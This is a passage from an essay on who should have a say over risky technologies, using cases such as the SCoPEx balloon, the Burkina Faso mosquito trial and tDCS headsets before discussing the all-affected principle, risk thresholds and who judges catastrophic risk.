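The first flight, planned for June 2021 from the Esrange space centre near Kiruna, would have tested only the balloon's steering, power and communications. It would have carried no particles or equipment to release them. The Keutsch Group pointed out that other operators had flown more than 300 stratospheric balloons in 2019. The team and the committee had planned to invite public comment once tests with particles began, according to *An Indigenous Group's Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice*. Waiting until then was reasonable if physical risk is all that matters.

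Kiruna is in Sápmi, the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and Russia's Kola peninsula. Nobody from SCoPEx had consulted them about the flight. The Saami Council, which represents them internationally, learned of the flight in February 2021 from two groups that campaign against geoengineering, the Indigenous Environmental Network and the ETC Group.

The Saami Council sent the committee an open letter on 24 February, warning that spraying particles could have extreme and unpredictable consequences and could weaken the pressure to cut emissions. In a summary of its objections, *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, the council also complained that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society at large. Almost all the committee's members were citizens or residents of the United States. The committee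 wrote in its draft plan for public engagement that no research project should have to answer questions about whether the prospect of geoengineering would discourage emission cuts. The council replied that the risks were too unusual for anyone to treat SCoPEx like other research.

The Saami Council's *Petition* objected to testing as a first step towards making the technology acceptable, and to the idea that humans should control the whole atmosphere. It didn't claim that the balloon would hurt anyone, and it accepted that even the experiment with particles might have little or no effect on the surroundings.

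The Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company that runs Esrange, said in its *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021) that the flight needed the committee's recommendation, but that the company would make the final decision on ethical as well as legal grounds. It called off the flight at the end of March. According to AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021), the committee also recommended consulting people in Sweden before any SCoPEx research took place there, and expected a delay until 2022.

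The Saami Council had no formal veto. In Mitchell, Agle and Wood's terms, it had a legitimate and urgent claim but little power. It succeeded because two bodies with more power took the claim seriously. Greenpeace Sweden and other environmental groups, which had already written to the company, made the objection harder to ignore.

The consultation in Sweden never took place. In August 2023 the team told the committee that it had suspended work, and in March 2024 Keutsch announced that he was no longer pursuing the experiment, according to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*. Jinnah and Dove (2025), in *Solar radiation management*, attribute the cancellation to both public engagement and technical issues. The council's objection clearly helped to stop the 2021 flight, but it does not fully explain why the whole project ended.

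### Whether a harmless test needs wider consent

The case for stopping a harmless balloon experiment depends on what it might lead to. Large-scale solar geoengineering would affect everybody. Each experiment could make it more practical and respectable, and would bring in more people whose careers depend on it. Given the Collingridge dilemma, people who object to its use have reason to object to the tests.

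The SCoPEx team maintained that it was running an experiment, not a test of geoengineering. It had chosen a balloon partly because anyone who deployed the technology would probably use aircraft. This distinction helps less than it seems to, because the team hoped to learn whether some particles could spare the ozone layer, and finding one would remove a leading objection to deployment. But the same measurements could have shown that calcium carbonate damages ozone. Opponents of deployment ought to welcome that result, which nobody can get without taking the measurements.

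Other harmless tests have failed for reasons that had little to do with physical danger. SPICE, a British project funded in 2010, planned to release a small amount of water from a balloon and hose. Its funders would pay for the outdoor test only if the team met five criteria, including public engagement, and an independent panel advised on whether it had. People also wanted to know who would own the technology. Jinnah and Dove report that the lead researcher eventually cancelled the test, partly because of a patent involving a team member.

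*When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?* (O'Loughlin and Visioni, 2025) proposes judging such experiments by their scientific rigour, safety, usefulness and transparency. SCoPEx would probably have done well on at least the first three, but the Saami Council's objection would have been just as strong, because it was about where the research might lead.

The council wanted researchers to wait for full global consensus, but hardly any experiment could meet that condition, since any government could block it for any reason. Countries that fear the technology may still want to know more about it. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2024, the African Group of countries warned that the technology posed "severe and maybe even existential risks", but also proposed a scientific consultative group with balanced regional membership. That year, two groups of advisers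 to the European Commission recommended a Europe-wide moratorium on deployment, with an exemption for responsible outdoor research.

A physically harmless test therefore doesn't seem to need the consent of everyone whom deployment might affect. But these people do have a claim to be heard on the research programme, because that is where funders and researchers decide whether to develop the technology. SCoPEx gave them no hearing on the programme, so the Saami Council objected to the only decision it could influence, which was whether to test a balloon's steering at Kiruna, where the Swedish Space Corporation had been launching scientific balloons since 1974.

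The Saami have a separate claim as hosts. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples calls for Indigenous peoples' free, prior and informed consent to projects that affect them, and Geoengineering Monitor's *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight* accuses SCoPEx of violating this right. Lawyers could argue over whether a few hours of flight overhead affects the Saami in the Declaration's sense, but asking them first would have taken the team very little effort.

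SCoPEx also shows a weakness in the provisional scheme's veto for host communities. The scheme relies on a team being able to ask elsewhere if one village refuses. The Saami Council believes SCoPEx came to Sweden roughly this way, after Indigenous peoples in the United States stopped it there. The team says its American balloon operator could no longer obtain launch services and that COVID-19 and scheduling problems ruled out the alternatives. Whichever account is right, a veto protects people poorly if a developer can keep asking until a community that needs the money agrees. Developers should have to tell each prospective host who has already refused.

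One of the lead investigators drew a different lesson from the Swedish flight, saying that next time "we won't be open in the same way". A team based mainly at the University of Washington had already tried being less open. In April 2024 it began spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how to brighten clouds. City staff had given permission, but the team kept the details quiet because it feared critics would try to stop the experiment. Critics did try to stop it after reading about it in the *New York Times*, and the city council voted unanimously to reject it. According to Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024), one person at the meeting complained that the organisers "went to great lengths to avoid any public scrutiny".

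The Alameda test did not stay secret, but tests elsewhere might. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* reports that similar experiments are advancing in less visible settings. This is a good argument for a law requiring researchers to announce all outdoor tests. An opinion piece, MIT Technology Review's *Why new proposals to restrict geoengineering are misguided* (2024), argues that burdensome rules discourage responsible researchers while others continue in secret. But publishing a notice is a light burden, and a researcher deterred by it probably has some other reason for staying quiet.

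### Mosquitoes in Souroukoudingan

The people who ran a mosquito trial in Burkina Faso say its hosts had agreed to it, but the government stopped it. All 21 million people in the country are at risk from malaria, which kills close to 30,000 of them each year, according to *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa*. Target Malaria, an international research consortium partly funded by the Gates Foundation, hopes eventually to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry the disease. Its 2025 trial used male mosquitoes altered to have almost only male offspring. Only females bite, so fewer females would mean less malaria. The altered males had no gene drive, so the change should die out instead of spreading.

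Target Malaria's *Target Malaria activities suspended in Burkina Faso* (2025) reports that the national biosafety agency authorised the release on 11 July and that the environmental agency gave a favourable opinion four days later. A health research ethics committee also approved. On 11 August the team released about 16,000 male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan, according to Kupferschmidt's *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria* (2025). On 18 August the authorities told the team to suspend all its activities, and on 22 August the research ministry announced that it had ended the project. The ministry supervises the biosafety agency, which had authorised the release six weeks earlier.

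Accounts of why Burkina Faso ended the project differ. According to Patinvoh (2025), in *Burkina*, the ministry gave no reason in its announcement. According to an abstract of Kupferschmidt's article, a disinformation campaign was followed by a raid on the research facilities, and the government cited concerns over the research and a lack of public support. APA News reported in *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (2025) that CVAB, a Burkinabè coalition that monitors biotechnology, had strongly criticised the release. The North Africa Post's *Burkina Faso grounds Gates-backed mosquito project amid sovereignty, ethics row* also describes a dispute about national sovereignty. Better safety data would not have answered an objection to foreign control, because that objection doesn't depend on the mosquitoes being dangerous.

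Target Malaria says that the communities at its field sites agreed to the work in their villages, but it doesn't explain who was asked or how they agreed. These details matter because consent to a release has to be collective. Unlike a patient who declines to join a drug trial, a household cannot refuse mosquitoes that its neighbours have accepted. A village chief could answer for everyone quickly, but might be wrong about what they think. More people could speak at a public meeting, though perhaps not those who dislike contradicting an elder. Asking each household in private would reveal more doubts, but somebody would have to decide what share must agree, such as the 80 per cent in the Indian land law.

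An experiment to fertilise the ocean with iron at Haida Gwaii, off the coast of British Columbia, shows what can go wrong when only some representatives agree. Only one of the islands' two Haida band councils, which are local Indigenous governments, consented, and many Haida people said that council did not express the majority's opinion. Consent worked better at the Great Barrier Reef, where researchers testing cloud brightening obtained it from an organisation that represents the area's traditional owners, and one of the organisation's observers took part in the experiment. The comparison, which comes from *Dimming the midnight sun?*, suggests that developers should check whether a community accepts its supposed representative before relying on that representative's consent.

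This test also applies to opponents. CVAB can criticise a trial on behalf of its members, and may well raise points that villagers would want to hear, but that doesn't entitle it to speak for Souroukoudingan. Burkina Faso's government has legal authority over the whole country, including people in neighbouring villages whom nobody had asked, but it is military-led, so one can't assume that it represents public opinion. A survey in the villages around the site would have been better evidence of public support, or the lack of it, than either CVAB's criticism or Target Malaria's assurance.

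A village can accept a risk for itself but not for the next village. This is a modest problem for modified mosquitoes without a gene drive. A few might fly beyond the village, but the genetic change should disappear, and a national regulator can reasonably decide on behalf of the neighbours. A gene drive could cross borders, so one village's consent would cover only a small part of the people exposed. The provisional scheme separates testing from release and allows a local veto over testing. But the first field trial of a gene drive that could spread without limit is already a release, so the governments of all the countries it might reach should share the decision.

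A refusal may also harm people outside the village. The August release could not have ended malaria in Burkina Faso. But if the technology would eventually have worked, each year of delay could mean many deaths, including in villages that would have welcomed it.

### Brain stimulation at home

Some technologies reach the public without an outdoor trial or a clear moment of release. Transcranial direct current stimulation, or tDCS, sends a weak electric current through the scalp to the brain. Researchers have studied it in humans since at least the mid-1960s. A few countries, including Australia and Singapore, have given some devices a degree of approval, and some doctors use it to treat depression or chronic pain. Companies also sell headsets directly to the public to improve concentration. However, while some studies have found modest effects, others have found none or negative ones.

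A committee of the US National Academy of Medicine chose transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) as one of three case studies, with telemedicine and regenerative medicine. Debra Mathews, Rachel Fabi and Anaeze Offodile explain the committee's method in *Imagining Governance for Emerging Technologies*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Each study begins with two short invented stories. In one of the tDCS stories, a psychiatrist in Sydney has treated 67-year-old Robyn's depression with tDCS. She moves to the United States, where the treatment is not approved, buys a "wellness aid" online for $250 and tries to copy her psychiatrist's settings. In the other, a schoolboy called Liam uses a headset, which its maker markets to adults, for computer games, homework and violin practice. His younger brother, who has attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, borrows it.

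The committee then reviews the technology's history. For tDCS, this includes brain surgery for psychiatric disorders, which harmed thousands of vulnerable patients. The committee describes current research and products, and examines how universities, health care, government, private companies, and volunteers and consumers each shape the technology. It lists the ethical questions and considers other inventions that might make the technology more powerful. Finally, it writes a story set 10 to 15 years ahead and asks whether the existing rules would be adequate. In the tDCS story, a software company has given brain-computer devices to over 90 per cent of its staff, and foreign hackers have attacked the finance chief's device.

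The analysis of different sectors showed that investors were reluctant to pay for consumer headsets, partly because patents were difficult to secure and partly because customers buy the device once instead of subscribing. Many customers also get bored and stop using it. So business models were influencing how the technology developed even though nobody had good evidence that it worked. A study of regulators alone might have missed this. Such committees often leave out investors and people from industry because of their conflicts of interest, but this one included them, which seems to have been worthwhile.

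The stories of Robyn and Liam make the risks easy to grasp, but they are a less satisfactory way to include users. A committee of experts invented both characters, so their concerns are only those the experts imagine users have. A real person in Robyn's position might care less about the headset's safety than about the price of seeing a psychiatrist. The method would be better if the committee tested each story on people who had bought the device.

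Robyn's case also shows that oversight of a technology depends on how it reaches people. In Sydney, a psychiatrist chose her settings, a regulator had approved the treatment and an insurer had agreed to pay for it, and any of them could have refused. When she orders a headset online, she deals only with the seller. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Federal Trade Commission all influence tDCS devices in the United States, but no single agency is responsible for everything that might go wrong with them.

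A reply to the article, published in *Making Space for Technology Governance* in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that better methods won't help until somebody has the power to use them. Its writer, who co-directs the Genetic Engineering and Society Center at North Carolina State University, helped draft the committee's principles and admired its work. But in the writer's view, technology governance in the United States happens at the regulatory stage, "largely (almost exclusively)" between the developer and a regulator with limited legal authority, and lobbying and a general belief that new technology is good for society keep it that way. The writer's remedy would be independent bodies that include the affected public and can restrict or permit a technology.

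Outsiders had a large influence on SCoPEx, Alameda and Souroukoudingan, so this description doesn't fit them well. But all three were tests, each with a place, a date and something for opponents to stop. A product on general sale usually has none of these, and the criticism is much more convincing there. If anything, it understates the problem in the case of tDCS. Liam's family bought a headset that the FDA did not regulate, so the developer had to negotiate very little with anyone.

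### Who notices harm, and who can stop it

After release, the people who notice a problem often cannot do anything about it. The table shows the likely pattern for a consumer headset.

| Group | What they are likely to notice | What they can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Users and families | Burns, headaches, changes of mood | Stop using it, complain or sue |
| Doctors | Similar symptoms in several patients | Warn patients and report to a regulator |
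| The company | Complaints and returns from all its customers | Change the design or withdraw it at any time |
| Independent researchers | Small or slow effects that need a comparison group | Publish the results |
| Insurers | A rise in claims | Charge more or refuse cover |
| Retailers | Returns and angry reviews | Stop selling it |
| Campaign groups and journalists | Cases that others have overlooked | Make the problem embarrassing |
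| Regulators | Whatever others report, and what inspections find | Order changes or a recall, within their legal powers |
| Courts | Only the cases that people bring | Award damages, sometimes order a halt |

Only the company is well placed both to notice most kinds of harm and to act on them quickly, but it also has the most to lose by doing so. A law that requires it to pass serious complaints to a regulator reduces this problem, provided that somebody checks that it complies. Users would still need a way to report directly to the regulator, because the company's staff may persuade customers to drop their complaints.

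Slow harms are harder to detect. If Liam's headset burns him, he and his parents will know at once. If it slightly impairs his memory over three years, they will probably blame computer games or adolescence, and the company will receive no complaint. Only a study comparing users with similar non-users is likely to find the effect, and sellers have little reason to pay for one. A regulator could make permission to sell temporary and renew it only if the company funds independent monitoring. For devices that don't need a regulator's approval, a legislature would have to create that power.

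Contracts also affect who looks for harm. A lawyer for the American health system MaineHealth, replying to the same article, wants developers and hospitals to assess risks at every stage of a product's life. The risks the lawyer lists include inadequate insurance and contracts that divide liability unfairly. If a contract makes the hospital pay for every injury, the developer has less reason to look for faults, even though it understands the device best.

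An order to withdraw a product works only if people can carry it out. Shops can stop selling a headset, but those already in people's homes will stay there unless their owners cooperate. The developer of an AI model can shut down its own service but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Living things are even harder to withdraw. In Burkina Faso, officials could seal the laboratory and order the destruction of the samples there, but about 16,000 mosquitoes were already outside. The ministry said that its technical services had handled them carefully. Because the mosquitoes carried no gene drive, their genetic change should have disappeared even if officials missed some.

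The wheat bacterium would be much worse in this respect. The regulator's veto over wide use is weaker than it looks in the provisional scheme. It would stop new sales but do nothing about the bacteria already in the soil, unless they had an off-switch and somebody had checked that it still worked.

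## The argument that a catastrophic technology concerns everyone

A regulator that cannot recall the wheat bacterium is still accountable to the people whose fields contain it. But if the bacterium could ruin crops across continents, most of the people in danger would live in countries that never licensed it. In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge thought that anyone affected by recombinant DNA should have a say over it. Extending his view to the whole world gives an argument with three steps.

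1. Anyone on whom a decision imposes a serious risk of grave harm has a claim to influence that decision.
2. Developing a catastrophic technology imposes a serious risk of grave harm on everyone alive.
3. Everyone alive therefore has a claim to influence decisions about developing a catastrophic technology.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but it is weaker than it may sound. If a person has a claim to influence a decision, the people making it owe her some chance to affect it, which could be anything from a hearing to a veto. More important considerations can also override her claim. Several well-known objections to arguments of this kind are objections to giving everybody a vote, which the conclusion does not require.

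### From Roman guardians to a giant gun

Step 1 is a narrow form of the all-affected principle. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the principle to the maxim "What touches all similarly must be approved by all" in the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian. *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice* (Warren, 2017) places the maxim in Roman private law, where it concerned guardians who shared responsibility for the same ward, so "all" meant a handful of people who could meet in one room.

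In 1970 the American political scientist Robert Dahl stated the best-known modern form of the principle, that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to participate in that government. He thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he immediately saw problems with it. A city's decisions on schools and zoning affect different residents, so some might need a vote on one and not the other. People who pay more tax might deserve more influence. A friend in Latin America told Dahl, half seriously, that people there should take part in United States elections because the results affected them so profoundly.

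The philosopher Robert Goodin went much further than Dahl's friend. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (Goodin, 2007), he concluded that we should in principle give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He admitted that this was impractical and looked for arrangements that might come close to it.

Fung and Gray ask only that affected people have some influence. They could vote, speak at a council meeting, join a protest, or benefit from a rule that makes decision-makers review their effects on outsiders. Most contributors to their book extend the principle from governments to companies, charities and individuals, which matters because a catastrophic technology may well come from a company.

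One example is Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* (2021). A billionaire who calls himself T. R. McHooligan builds the biggest gun in the world in Texas and uses it to fire sulphur into the atmosphere, which cools the planet. Some places get a milder climate or escape rising seas, while others get worse storms. Texas doesn't care because its politics are so libertarian, and the federal government is so dysfunctional that it doesn't notice. Other countries send spies, and one sends soldiers in the name of "climate peacekeeping".

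Fung and Gray then imagine a well-governed United States whose people support McHooligan because they expect to gain from the cooling. On the usual view of democracy, the decision would be fully democratic because the country's citizens would have had their say, even though the people with the worse storms would have had none. A novel can't show how real governments would behave, but this version shows that better democracy inside a country won't protect foreigners when the country gains at their expense.

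Goodin's chapter in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024) explains that drawing electorates by territory made more sense when the people whose actions affected each other most were neighbours. If Japan had been a democracy just before Commodore Perry's ships arrived, an electorate of everyone in Japan would have included nearly everyone affected by Japanese decisions. A gun that changes the whole world's climate would affect people everywhere, so territory would no longer determine who is affected.

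### Nearly every act affects somebody

A baker who raises his prices, a neighbour who paints her door orange and a central bank that changes interest rates all affect someone. If everyone affected could demand a say, little would get done. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, replies that only some effects count. Icelanders should have no say in the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, because none of their interests depends on it, but they do have an interest in which hairspray Waco's teachers use if the spray destroys the ozone layer.

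Carol Gould, in a chapter of *Taming Economic Power* (Fung and Gray, 2024), proposes a stricter threshold. She would give outsiders input into a decision when it could seriously affect their ability to realise their basic human rights. Step 1 uses a similar threshold, and the baker and the neighbour fall far short of it.

A decision can matter enormously to a person without entitling her to help make it. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, mentions appointments. A candidate may have her whole career at stake, but nobody thinks she should join the selection committee. One could reply that the committee doesn't harm the people it turns down, but a judge who sends a burglar to prison for five years certainly harms him, and the burglar still has no vote on his sentence. He does have a right to speak before the judge decides, and most people would be outraged if he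 didn't. His case counts against giving everyone affected a vote, but it supports giving them a hearing.

"Harm" also needs a definition. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) points out that John Stuart Mill's followers have long had this problem, because Mill thought that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. A religious fundamentalist may feel harmed by the thought of his neighbours' homosexual relationships. A good definition has to exclude that feeling without letting officials decide what is good for everyone. This is a serious problem for a general all-affected principle, but it hardly arises with a technology that might kill a tenth of humanity.

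A more basic challenge is to explain why being affected should give anyone a right to take part. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* (2021) rejects three reasons that philosophers have offered: that participation protects people's interests, that it lets them govern themselves, and that it increases welfare. Miller objects to the first reason because giving votes to a group that the majority already ignores may change nothing, since the majority can outvote it.

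That is a good reply about an ordinary minority but a weaker one here. A majority cannot impose a worldwide catastrophe on others and stay safe itself, so voters who protect themselves also protect everyone else. They may still disagree about how much risk the benefits justify.

### Who is affected depends on what is decided

Suppose the ministry can pay for either the wheat bacterium, which would affect the villagers by the stream, or a flood wall, which would affect the people in another valley. If only people affected by the final decision may take part, nobody can know who should vote until the vote is over. Lagerspetz sets out this puzzle with two people and says that both should obviously take part whatever the outcome.

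Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any of the options could affect. But the ministry could have spent the same money on almost anything, so this group quickly grows to include the whole world. Lagerspetz thinks this makes the principle useless for its original purpose, which was to decide where to draw the boundaries of a democracy, since Goodin's answer is that ideally there would be none.

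Arrhenius answers a related worry, that each decision would need its own electorate, by arguing that a principle can be right as an ideal even if it is unworkable as a procedure. Utilitarians, who think we should do whatever produces the most well-being, don't work out the consequences of every promise. They follow rules of thumb and use the ideal to judge which rules are good. Lagerspetz replies that utilitarians can at least measure how close they have come to their ideal. If the whole world can't vote on a flood wall, the principle gives no reason to think that a national vote is closer to the ideal than a village one.

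Lagerspetz seems right about flood walls, but the puzzle mostly disappears with a catastrophic technology, because the same people are affected whatever developers decide. If developers go ahead, they endanger everyone, and if they stop, people everywhere may lose the technology's benefits. He remarks that even the keenest supporters of global democracy would give a world government only a few genuinely global issues. A decision that might kill people in every country seems as strong a candidate as any. Someone would still have to establish that the technology could be catastrophic, which raises the separate question of who judges the risk.

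### Only people under an authority's commands

A rival view, the all-subjected principle, holds that only people who must obey an authority's decisions have a right to take part in making them. Texans must obey Texan law, so they get a vote on it. McHooligan's gun may bring worse storms to Bangladesh, but nobody there has to obey an order because of it, so on this view Bangladeshis have no right to help decide about it.

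Arrhenius uses a hypothetical case to challenge the view that only a country's residents should take part in its decisions. The US government wants to test a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere and expects the fallout to kill several people. It can hold the test over Nevada, where the fallout would affect only Americans, or near the Mexican border, where the wind would carry it to Mexicans. The government holds a referendum, and Americans choose the border. If only residents should have a vote, this decision is perfectly democratic, even though the Mexicans it would kill had no say.

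Miller, who thinks the all-subjected principle is the better of the two but incomplete, answers that people outside can demand that decision-makers give their interests due consideration, and sometimes that decision-makers consult them. A right to join in making the decision is much rarer. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, also separates having one's interests counted from having a share in the decision. She lived in Britain as a foreigner during the Brexit referendum, which affected her greatly. She thinks she should have had some influence because she contributed to the country's common life, not because the referendum affected her.

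The all-subjected principle may not exclude foreigners anyway. Goodin points out that states claim the power to prosecute counterfeiters, pirates and terrorists of any nationality, wherever they act, so almost everyone is formally subject to the laws of many countries. Miller replies that subjection matters when power shapes a person's life by opening some options and closing others, because this puts the person at risk of domination. On this view, being subject to a law that most people will never notice doesn't count.

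By that standard, a company that might accidentally kill everyone has a great deal of power, even though it issues no commands, because it could close off every option a person has. Due consideration of people's interests would be an adequate safeguard if someone impartial did the considering. But developers gain by going ahead, so they cannot be relied on to weigh strangers' interests fairly without hearing from them.

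Anna Stilz, another contributor to Fung and Gray's book, worries that outsiders' influence would undermine self-government. People who share values should be able to run their own affairs, and outsiders might impose different priorities on them. This is a strong objection to letting rich countries without malaria decide whether Burkina Faso may release modified mosquitoes. It has less force when outsiders claim a say only in cases of grave danger, because self-government has never included a right to endanger the lives of people elsewhere.

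### When it is acceptable to impose a risk

People expose strangers to danger all the time. A woman who drives to the shops slightly raises a cyclist's chance of dying, and she doesn't ask his permission. If people needed permission to impose such small risks, hardly anyone could leave home.

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, but he accepts exposing someone if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Cars endanger a cyclist, for example, but he also benefits from ambulances and deliveries and may drive a car too. Hansson rejects the common method of comparing total risks with total benefits, because the benefits can be greater in total even when one group is in danger and another gets the profits.

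Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposes starting by asking who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides on it. The same person can have several of these roles, and the analyst looks for combinations that are ethically troubling. With a catastrophic technology, the directors of the company developing it have all three roles. A herder without electricity is just as exposed, may benefit late or never, and has no say in the decision. It is mildly reassuring that the directors would also die in a catastrophe, but unlike the herder, they are paid to accept that danger.

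Unlike catastrophic technology, driving also involves reciprocal risks. The cyclist can later become a driver, but the herder will never be able to put the directors in comparable danger. A developer relying on Hansson's exception would therefore need to show that people like the herder gain something substantial.

Hansson's test concerns whether a risk is acceptable, while step 1 concerns who may influence the decision, and satisfying one doesn't satisfy the other. A developer could listen to the herder and still expose him to a risk that brings him no benefit. But the test gives developers a reason to listen, because they can't know whether a system works to his advantage without learning what he considers an advantage.

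### Three ways to expect 8,000 deaths

Step 1 applies only to a serious risk, so somebody has to say how large a risk must be to count as serious. Setting a threshold for the chance that a given person dies works badly for catastrophic technologies. The three invented cases in the table show why.

| Source of danger | What might happen | People exposed | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
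| An engineered microbe | A one-in-a-million chance that everyone on Earth dies | 8 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 |
| A dam | A one-in-a-thousand chance that everyone in the region below dies | 8 million | 1 in 1,000 | 8,000 |
| A household product that everyone uses | Separate fatal accidents, unconnected with one another | 8 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 |

Expected deaths are the number of people who could die multiplied by the chance that they do. This comes to 8,000 for both the microbe (8 billion divided by a million) and the dam (8 million divided by a thousand). "Risk" can refer to either of the last two columns. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists both the probability of an unwanted event and its statistical expectation value among the common technical meanings of the word. The microbe and the dam are equally risky in expected deaths, but a person living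 below the dam is a thousand times as likely to be killed by the dam as by the microbe.

Suppose a government gives people a say whenever a project exposes them to more than a one-in-100,000 chance of death. The 8 million people below the dam would get a say. Nobody would get one on the microbe, even though it might end the human race. The threshold also treats the microbe exactly like the household product, which would almost certainly kill about 8,000 people. The other 8 billion could then ban the product, whereas the microbe could leave no survivors to ban it.

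Lowering the threshold to one in a million would include the microbe, but it would also give the whole world a say over the household product and many other ordinary things. A threshold of 1,000 expected deaths would exclude too many people. If a reckless experiment gave one man an even chance of dying, the expected number of deaths would be 0.5, so he would have no claim.

Part of the answer is to judge whole programmes instead of single projects. A thousand experiments that each have a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone together carry about a one-in-a-thousand chance, which is as bad for each person as living below the dam. A government that checked the experiments one at a time would never find a risk above its threshold.

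It also seems reasonable to count the size of the disaster separately from each person's risk. Someone who dies along with everyone else also loses her children and everything she hoped would outlast her, so the harm to her is worse than that of an ordinary death, though perhaps not a thousand times worse. A workable rule would therefore give people a claim if either their own risk passes a threshold or a project has a credible chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe, however small each person's share of the risk. This rule widens the meaning of "serious risk" in step 1, and much then depends on who decides what is credible.

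### Who judges the probability

The numbers in the table are certain only because they are invented. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) describes a 2012 survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers about machines able to do most human jobs. The median respondent gave an 8% chance that the long-run result would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". If that meant everyone's death, each person's risk would be 80 times that of someone living below the dam, and the arguments over tiny thresholds would be irrelevant.

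Beckstead and Ord warn against taking the number at face value. Only 29 of the 100 researchers replied, and their expertise was in building AI, not in forecasting its effects on society. Predictions about AI had a mixed record, and the survey is very old by the standards of the field. But Beckstead and Ord are just as critical of the experts who saw little to worry about. In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers was generally sceptical of radical outcomes and suggested reassuring the public. The panel gave no reasons, and concerned members of the public had no representative at the meeting.

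Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that many more people should judge catastrophic risks. They say the study of existential risk grew out of an unusual set of beliefs, including that the future could contain vast numbers of happy, technologically enhanced beings and that creating this future is overwhelmingly important. People who believe this may see slower technological progress as a disaster, while others see faster progress as the danger. Most of the field's researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors fund a disproportionate share of the work.

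Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for democratising these judgements. Human survival is a shared project, so anybody who wants to exclude some people's views needs a compelling argument. Diverse groups also make better judgements. Cremer and Kemp cite theoretical work and computer models by Hong and Page in which diverse groups of problem-solvers beat more uniform groups whose members were individually more accurate. Finally, citizens can act as a brake, because voters are unlikely to approve of something that could kill a large share of them. Cremer and Kemp would send proposals for reducing risk through deliberative assemblies and then to a wider group of ordinary citizens for approval.

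They anticipate the reply that these researchers are only scholars and decide nothing, and answer that the field's ideas have already reached a UN Secretary-General's report and a British prime minister. They also concede that almost everyone would want to avoid extinction, whatever else they value. Their complaint about unrepresentative values is therefore weaker for a technology that might kill everyone than for one that might "permanently cripple civilisation", because people can disagree about what counts as crippling it.

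Two further replies seem stronger. First, laypeople can't pool their opinions to work out whether a mirror bacterium would evade the immune system. The models that Cremer and Kemp cite describe people who can all make some headway on a problem, and most of us could make none on this question. Second, the public can be cautious about the wrong things. People who feared nuclear power more than coal, for example, were worrying about the technology that had killed fewer people. Cremer and Kemp note the common complaint that citizens are too risk-averse about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms, but they treat caution mainly as a strength.

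These replies support Harvey Brooks's division of the work between experts and laypeople, which fits Cremer and Kemp's advice to separate the science of catastrophe from its ethics as far as possible. Specialists would publish the range of their estimates and explain why they disagree, but they would not decide alone what to do if half of them put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and the other half at one in a million. The division won't be perfectly clean, because how much evidence of danger to demand is partly a value judgement.

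Somebody also has to decide which dangers are serious enough to give everyone a say. Developers could deny the public that say by being optimistic about the risks, but if any critic could decide, even harmless technologies would qualify. A sensible test is whether independent specialists can describe how the catastrophe would happen and a fair number of them can't rule it out. The warning about mirror life would pass this test.

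A developer could accept the estimate and still deny imposing the risk, arguing that a rival would build the same thing a few months later. Each company in a race may be right about this. But if ten companies all make this argument, together they still create the danger, and people can address their claim to the whole industry and the governments that regulate it.

### Benefits that never arrive

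Step 2 mentions only harm, but stopping a technology also means losing its benefits. Beckstead and Ord point out that life expectancy in the United Kingdom rose from about 40 to 80 over 150 years, that average income rose more than sevenfold, and that technology was responsible for much of both gains. In a case study in their chapter, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh add that once a technology such as geoengineering is available, not using it is also a decision.

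Lagerspetz thinks it is clear that only harms, and not missed benefits, can give people a right to take part. This fits the ordinary view that poisoning a man is worse than failing to invent a medicine for him. But someone dying of a disease that an AI system might have cured has as much at stake in a pause as anyone has in going ahead.

As a rough calculation, suppose a technology would prevent a million deaths a year, and delaying it by a year would remove some chance that it kills all 8 billion people. Counting only people now alive, the delay would prevent more expected deaths than it causes if the chance it removes is greater than one in 8,000. If it removed only a one-in-a-million chance, it would cause 125 times as many expected deaths as it prevented.

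This calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them could justify a delay even if the risk were much smaller. Cremer and Kemp are wary of counting them, because a large enough imagined population can make almost any sacrifice look worthwhile. The calculation also does not address Hansson's question of whether the people who would be cured are the same people in danger.

Measures to prevent a catastrophe can also threaten everyone. Cremer and Kemp discuss the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that some future technologies might be safe only under worldwide surveillance, perhaps with every citizen wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. They fear that a government could use such a system to keep itself in power.

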